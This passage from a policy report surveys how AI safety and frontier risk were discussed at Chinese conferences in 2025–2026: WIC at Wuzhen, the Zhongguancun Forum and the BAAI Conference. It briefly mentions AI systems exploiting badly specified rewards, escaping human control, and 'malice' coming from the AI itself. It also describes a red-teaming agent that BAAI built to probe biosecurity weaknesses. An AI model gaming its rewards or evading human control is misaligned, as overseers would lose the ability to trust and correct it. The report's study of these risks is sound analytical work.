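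*让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, who saw content as the outstanding problem with generative AI, specifically whether a model's output is accurate and fits human values. Content is a natural subject for a conference run by an internet regulator. The paper also quotes Hu Naying of CAICT, who described China's approach as regulation by risk level, controls over a system's whole life and supporting technical standards.

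### Open models and the initiative

At the "AI Wuzhen Dialogue", part of the main forum, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, which builds open models, argued that closed models carry the same kinds of risk as open ones, and that malice can come from people or from the AI itself. But he conceded that open release may make the problems bigger. He said his colleagues were responding by analysing their models and limiting some of the abilities of the open versions.

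Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, agreed. He said that a company can fix a closed model at any time but cannot take back an open one. Open models also lack the filters that a company puts around its own service, so their safety depends on what the developers have trained into them, which outside developers may also get around. He added that open release spreads AI faster. Critics of open-weight models make much the same points, but here they came from two of the companies that have gained most from releasing such models. Neither man is reported to have named an ability too dangerous to release, or a test that would identify one.

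The summit's main document was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. It contains 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. It calls on governments, companies and the public to give development and safety equal weight, and to treat openness as the starting point for governing AI. The Paper and Science and Technology Daily give the headings but none of the individual proposals on security, so it is unclear whether these deal with dangerous capabilities or only with ordinary software security. The commentary in Qiushi does not clarify this either. It defends open models as cheaper for developing countries and attacks states and companies that try to keep AI to themselves, but does not discuss the extra risks that Liu described.

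A second result was a plan to support research, events and publications on cyberspace, with cybersecurity as one of its five fields. WIC also gave out technology awards and selected 11 exemplary projects from more than 360 entries, but none of this is a tool for testing AI models.

### The committee on AI and its 2025 report

WIC set up its Specialized Committee on AI in 2024. The committee had more than 190 experts by late 2025 and divides its work into three programmes, on standards, industry, and safety and governance, according to China Daily (2025). Its chief chair is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the AI Safety and Governance Program. Zeng also spoke at GDEC's security forum in 2025, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge researcher who was the first executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. WIC lists Alibaba,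 Tencent, CAICT and the large state telecoms companies among the member bodies, with the model developer MiniMax as an observer.

In November 2025 the programme released a report at Wuzhen, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, with contributions from about 40 experts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues argue that no country can contain the risks of AI alone, because data, algorithms and models cross borders, and that existing efforts are too fragmented. They put safety first among the aims of a global system. To show the urgency, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press attention.

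The risks in the report include threats to strategic stability and "even human survival". The contributors discuss the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, for missiles and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. By Concordia AI's account they make three main proposals, all centred on the UN:

- Countries would agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons-related fields.
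- They would warn each other of dangers across borders, using shared evaluation tools and testing platforms. At present only a small group of countries takes part in joint safety tests of frontier models.
- If someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols would come into force, which could mean suspending an experiment or halting the deployment of a model.

The last proposal goes well beyond anything in the Chair's Statement from WAIC.

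Zeng and colleagues look to other fields for models. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical help, and a separate convention requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments regular scientific assessments, and the World Trade Organization settles disputes with binding rulings. But all of these rest on agreements between governments, and the nuclear and trade treaties took years to negotiate. The report is intended only as a reference. Its contributors also criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking, and Washington would have to overlook that criticism to join such a system.

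WIC's announcement, which China Daily carried, was much milder. It lists better coordination of "risk response", capacity building, compliance reviews and scientific assessment, but leaves out human survival and emergency halts. Some of the contributors' institutions were also less alarmed. Two CAICT staff had helped with the report, but 16 days later CAICT published its own 58-page study, in which it rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the danger, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term.

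### The planned report on frontier AI

The committee made frontier risk one of its themes for 2026. On 20 March its safety programme and Zeng's institute held a symposium in Beijing, "Frontier AI Development and Its Safety Risks", where more than 50 experts discussed the outline of a second report. Zeng said the report would set out where countries agree and disagree about the risks of frontier AI, and whether existing governance can keep up. Participants came from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, among others. The World Internet Conference planned to make this an annual series and release the first findings at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit.

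WIC's Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong in April included an AI Security and Governance Forum. CNCERT was one of the organisers, and the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, attended, according to China Daily (2026). The World Internet Conference (2026) announced beforehand that the agenda would cover technical weaknesses, the risks of AI agents, standard-setting, and the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of national guidelines. At another forum at the summit, eight think tanks presented reports on topics including AI evaluation and safety, according to BCCCI's *WIC Think Tank Cooperation Program releases research outcomes at 2026 Asia-Pacific Summit* (2026).

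The report on frontier AI that WIC had announced eight months earlier does not seem to have come out as planned at the Wuzhen summit, which was devoted to open AI. Science and Technology Daily and The Paper do not mention it in their accounts of the summit's results, and Zeng did not bring it up when Guangming Online interviewed him there. The report may be late, or the committee may have presented it at a session the press did not cover.

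In the interview, Zeng rejected the idea that safety has to be traded off against development. He said research had shown that a model can be highly safe without any real loss in its ability to solve problems, but he didn't describe the research. He wanted governments to offer safety as a public service by finding hazards and warning companies in time. He also wanted countries to notify each other of safety incidents so that they don't each have to learn from the same accident. This is close to the early warning in the 2025 report, but he didn't mention halting experiments or deployment.

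### Experts and political leaders

After the 2025 summit, Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet China's top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk at WIC. The official summaries of that year's opening and plenary sessions had barely mentioned AI and had left out AI safety. In 2026, AI was the main subject and had its own ministerial meeting, but the premier's reported remarks were about openness and cybersecurity. The people who spoke of malicious AI, irreversible releases or human survival were two engineers and a law professor. Concordia AI's conclusion therefore still holds for Wuzhen, though it would no longer be true of Chinese politics in general after Xi's speech in Shanghai.

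The CAC falls between the two groups. It sent a senior official to the Hong Kong forum, and by September it was itself raising loss of control as a risk. Concordia AI had suggested that the 2025 report might influence the regulator, and the timing is consistent with that. But the second version of the Safety Governance Framework, which the CAC posted on its website two months before the report came out, already covered loss of control, so the regulator may not have needed Wuzhen's experts to raise the subject.

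## The Zhongguancun Forum and the BAAI Conference in Beijing

Beijing has two other large annual meetings where AI is a major subject. The Zhongguancun (ZGC) Forum, named after the city's technology district, is a national event on science, technology and innovation. The BAAI Conference is a research conference run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In 2026, the forum was held in March and the conference in June, both before GDEC, and some people went to all three. Zhu Jun, the Tsinghua professor who founded Shengshu, spoke at each, at least twice about world models. The ZGC Forum attracts higher-ranking politicians, but the BAAI Conference has done far more on AI safety.

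### The hosts of the Zhongguancun Forum

The ZGC Forum began in 2007, long before most of the venues that now discuss AI governance. The Beijing Municipal Government's *About ZGC Forum* describes it as a national platform for international exchange on high technology, and links the Zhongguancun district to China's pursuit of self-reliance in science. The past themes it lists are nearly all about innovation, cooperation or new industries, and none mentions safety or governance.

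*2026 Zhongguancun Forum Exhibition* (2026), a notice from Huairou Science City, a state research zone on the edge of Beijing, lists eight organisers of the forum's exhibition: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the commission that supervises state-owned companies, the national academies of sciences and engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Beijing municipal government. *2026 ZGC Forum Focuses on Global Innovation* (Liang, Sun and Hua, 2026) names the first three as joint organisers of the forum itself. Most of the eight fund, build or promote technology. Neither the CAC, which co-hosts GDEC and runs Wuzhen, nor the foreign ministry, which co-hosted WAIC in 2025, is among them.

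### The forum of March 2026

The 2026 forum ran from 25 to 29 March under the theme "Full Integration Between Technological and Industrial Innovation". It had more than 100 events and over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and regions, according to CGTN's *2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference Begins in Beijing* (2026). Sixty of the events were parallel forums on subjects such as 6G, brain-computer interfaces and gene therapy. The organisers also planned more than 20 matchmaking sessions for technology buyers and sellers, and over 500 projects were due to be pitched to investors.

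Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang opened the forum. He sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body, and outranks Yin Li, the most senior speaker at GDEC. Ding called for a "global technology community" and more joint research. Cheng and Yang (2026) report in *China promotes open science cooperation* that he also asked countries to deal properly with the regulatory conflicts, social risks and ethical challenges that new technology may bring. That is more than Yin reportedly said about risk in July, but Ding was talking about technology in general and doesn't seem to have mentioned any danger specific to AI.

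The main document of the opening day was an action plan for open science, in which China promised foreign researchers access to ten large facilities, including particle observatories and fusion devices. The plan is not directly relevant to AI safety.

### The AI Theme Day

The forum's AI programme began on 27 March with a core forum on open-source AI, followed by six parallel forums. At the core forum, the organisers announced FlagOS 2.0, open-source software that helps AI models run on chips from different makers, and launched an open-source alliance and a city AI association. They also promoted a nine-kilometre "innovation belt" along an old railway line, which Haidian district hopes will attract foreign investors, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *AI Day to open Friday at Zhongguancun Forum* (2026). The side events included a hackathon for 300 young developers.

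Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was announced as a speaker at the open-source forum. He told reporters at the Zhongguancun Forum that China's willingness to share large models could speed up innovation everywhere and give the country an edge over closed systems abroad. Engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba admitted at Wuzhen in November that open release can make a model's risks harder to contain, but no such discussion appears in accounts of the Zhongguancun sessions.

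The Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) singles out two of the six parallel forums. The AI Future Forum was for investors and start-ups. Zhu Jun showed how a world model can help a robot play chess and fold clothes, and two other companies presented training data for robots and links between Chinese-made chips, according to China Securities Journal's *AI创新加速落地 硬核成果重构产业生态* (2026). The planned highlights of the forum on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle roughly the full range of human tasks) were a new version of a "general intelligent agent" called TongTong, a control system for robots, an AI teaching platform for schools and a set of tools for building industrial agents. They did not include loss of control, though the topic might seem a natural fit for that forum.

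The rest of the AI programme was similar. Huanqiu's *论坛抢先看* (2026), a preview of the week, describes forums on AI in health care, ultra-high-definition video and display screens, as well as a short-video contest, but mentions no session on safety. The health forum came closest, since its guests were to include someone from an international body for the responsible governance of medical AI.

### Governance sessions at the Zhongguancun Forum

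Two sessions at the 2026 forum had governance in their titles. Renmin University of China hosted an AI Young Scientists Forum with a panel on AI ethics and governance. Its moderator, Younas (2026), lists the subjects in *Moderation and Contributions at Zhongguancun Forum AI Young Scientists Forum 2026* as ethics, governance frameworks, cultural perspectives and international cooperation. The forum launched a youth initiative for "AI with Warmth" and released a report on AI and culture from a UNESCO-affiliated centre. Younas does not name any specific risks the panel discussed.

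The other session, organised by a Tsinghua research centre on 28 March, was about governing science and technology in general. Participants focused mostly on reforming international scientific organisations, judging by Tsinghua University's *The 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026). Dong Le, executive vice-president of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also gave an interview on global AI governance after the forum on general AI. Dong Senhe (2026) headlines the interview with the claim that China's solutions "prioritize inclusiveness". In Chinese diplomacy, inclusiveness usually means wider access to the technology.

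Safety was not visibly a topic of the AI events that the organisers advertised, and the known results of the week include no test or standard for safe AI. With 60 parallel forums, though, the programme may well have included a safety session that the press did not report.

### BAAI and its conference

BAAI is a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. It builds large AI models, and says it has released more than 200 of them openly and that users have downloaded them over a billion times. It has also helped set up several start-ups. Its annual conference began in 2019, and China's AI community has nicknamed it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the country's most-watched television show.

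Because BAAI is a research institute rather than a ministry, it doesn't need several government departments to agree on a conference theme, and it has no obvious reason to end with a declaration that foreign governments can accept. It invites speakers for their results, so they can spend a whole talk on a technical problem and raise dangers for which nobody has a policy yet. But BAAI also has its own interests. It presents its latest models at the opening ceremony, and most press coverage of the conference is about them.

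Officials attend the BAAI Conference in some years. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens* (2025) reports that Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening and promised support for talent, open-source models and AI in industry. His speech would have suited GDEC equally well, and the article reports no remark by him about risk.

### The conference of June 2026

The eighth conference took place on 12 and 13 June at the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI claims more than 10,000 visitors on site and over five million viewers online. In *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, Liu (2026) counts 25 thematic seminars and 200 talks and dialogues, with more than 200 experts and 40 company founders and executives.

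The programme focused mainly on world models and agents. The number of forums on agents rose from one in 2025 to three, and three more dealt with robots and world models, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕* (2026). Viewers could send a digital double to listen to parallel sessions for them.

BAAI's main release was a world model called Physis-v0.1. It converts video, depth images, 3D scans and touch data into a common description of a physical situation, then predicts the situation's next state, much as a language model predicts the next word. Wang Zhongyuan, the institute's president, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that world-model research lacks real-world data, has not settled on a method and has no adequate way to evaluate its models.

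BAAI and CGTN (2026) both list AI safety among the conference's topics, but neither names a forum devoted to it or any speakers for one, so the number of safety sessions is unknown.

### Diffie, Barto and self-improving AI

Whitfield Diffie, who shared the 2015 Turing Award for his work on modern cryptography, gave a keynote entitled "Security For AI Agents". He argued for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, and for stronger confinement of agents, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026). Confinement, which limits the files, networks and tools an agent can reach, reduces the damage from an agent that a hacker has taken over or one that misbehaves on its own, so Diffie's proposal is relevant to both meanings of anquan.

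Diffie predicted that machines would be doing everything by 2050 or earlier, and that people would be unable to manage without them. In a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI, he said that humans and AI would come to understand each other better. Researchers who worry about loss of control would probably find such dependence on machines more troubling than he did.

Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke by video link. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and Barto warned about badly specified rewards, which a system may learn to collect in ways its designers did not intend. This long-standing problem in AI safety becomes more serious as systems gain more freedom to act. Barto also expects reinforcement learning to be central to autonomous AI that improves itself.

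Self-improvement came up again in a panel on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. Besides Wang and Zhu, the speakers included Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model project. According to BAAI's press release, they agreed that self-evolving AI could catalyze further progress. At WAIC a year earlier, Zheng Nanning had treated the same prospect as a danger. The press release may have left out any doubts the panel expressed, but it does report that Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI's board, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed the risks of deploying agents on a large scale.

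### Huang Tiejun's levels of risk

Huang himself made the starkest remarks about loss of control, at the end of a closing talk that was mostly about brains and neural networks. He returned to a scale of AI development he first presented at the 2024 conference. At Level 0, which he regards as over, AI thinks less well than people, and the main danger is that people misuse it. At Level 1, which he says is happening now, AI surpasses human thinking, and people have to choose between giving up effort and trusting the machines rationally.

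The later levels are more speculative. Huang expects Level 2 in about 2035, when robots will surpass people physically and we will no longer be able to restrain them. At Level 3 machines become conscious, and at Level 4 they become self-aware and may reduce humans to a secondary species. At Level 5 AI goes beyond human knowledge and the design of the human brain, and perhaps explores the universe alone.

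The chairman of a leading Chinese institute was thus talking openly about loss of control two years before Xi Jinping did so in Shanghai. But the scale is of little practical use, because Huanqiu's account contains no test for when AI has reached a level and no measure to keep it from reaching the next one. The steps to consciousness and self-awareness are also debatable, since an AI system could escape human control without being conscious.

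### The tool for finding biological risks

BAAI's most useful contribution to safety in 2026 was a biosecurity agent, one of four agents it released at the opening. The others were for heart scans, scientific research and personal assistance. The biosecurity agent acts as an attacker, looking for weaknesses that would let someone use AI agents to obtain dangerous biological knowledge or design harmful proteins, so that developers can find them before a real attacker does. According to HyperAI Super Neural, the work also connects computer simulation with laboratory validation.

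This directly addresses a frontier risk that the Chair's Statement at WAIC left out a month later. However, much depends on how BAAI uses the agent, and the press accounts include no results and don't identify the models it has tested. A program that is good at finding ways to design harmful proteins also needs careful protection, but the press accounts don't discuss who will have access to it.

### The safety forum of 2023 and later years

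The BAAI Conference became known abroad for safety in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. It devoted a forum on 10 June to AI safety and alignment. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) translates the forum's name as "AI Security and Alignment". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was scheduled to give his first speech to a Chinese audience there, and Geoffrey Hinton to close the forum. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, spoke with the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Russell said his most pressing concern was the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

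China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) describes AI risks and ethics as a particular focus of the whole conference, which also had speakers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. A vice-minister of science spoke at the opening. Global Times (2023) reported that some of the scientists wanted countries to work together on a legal framework for AI, but also pointed to attempts to "decouple" China and the United States.

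It is unclear whether the conference has held a separate safety forum every year since, but it has continued to cover the subject. Huang presented his levels of risk in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who had proposed risk thresholds at WAIC the summer before, gave a keynote in 2025, when one of the four official themes was the "sustainable development of AI". In 2026 the best-documented safety material was a keynote, part of a closing talk and one software tool. Huanqiu lists Meta and Nvidia among the foreign institutions that year, but the reports name no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The heads of Western laboratories no longer seem to use the conference to discuss safety with Chinese scientists.

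### Other events and the division of work

AI safety is also discussed at several more specialised meetings in Beijing. The sub-forum on "AI Security and Governance" at the city's AI industry conference, on 1 March 2026, covered AI risks, the trusted exchange of data and legal safeguards. The Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center also opened there. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the centre will test data and AI systems, assess risks and develop standards, and it supports a plan by Mentougou, a district in western Beijing, to become a pilot zone for digital security. A permanent testing centre could matter more than another declaration, but its published tasks don't mention frontier risk, and most of the other results that day were products for government offices, courts and hospitals.

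The China Development Forum, where a State Council research centre brings officials together with foreign executives and economists, held a session on AI governance on 23 March, two days before the ZGC Forum opened. According to the China Development Research Foundation (2026), Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, told the session that humanity must firmly prevent AI from developing abilities beyond human control, and that this would take international cooperation. He was blunter than any speaker in the reports from Zhongguancun. In June, the Internet Security Conference planned sessions on AI that finds software flaws and on frameworks for governing agents. Huanqiu's *ISC.AI 2026定档6月24日* (2026) describes the conference's theme as a shift in cybersecurity from people fighting people to AI fighting AI. The security company 360 planned to show its products there.

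The venues divide the work roughly by host. The ZGC Forum is where the science and industry ministries display new technology and look for investors and foreign partners. BAAI's conference is for researchers, who can discuss confinement, badly specified rewards or loss of human control without having to make policy. GDEC covers cities and the digital economy, and leaves most of its security discussion to the cybersecurity industry. The AI industry conference deals more with local implementation. Lawyers have their own meeting in July, which the UIBE law school organised in 2026 under the slogan of a "Global Compact for the Intelligent Age". Nobody seems to have planned this division, and the same institutions appear at several of the events. BAAI showed open-source software at Zhongguancun in March and a biosecurity tool at its own conference in June, and its president spoke about robot brains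 at GDEC in July.
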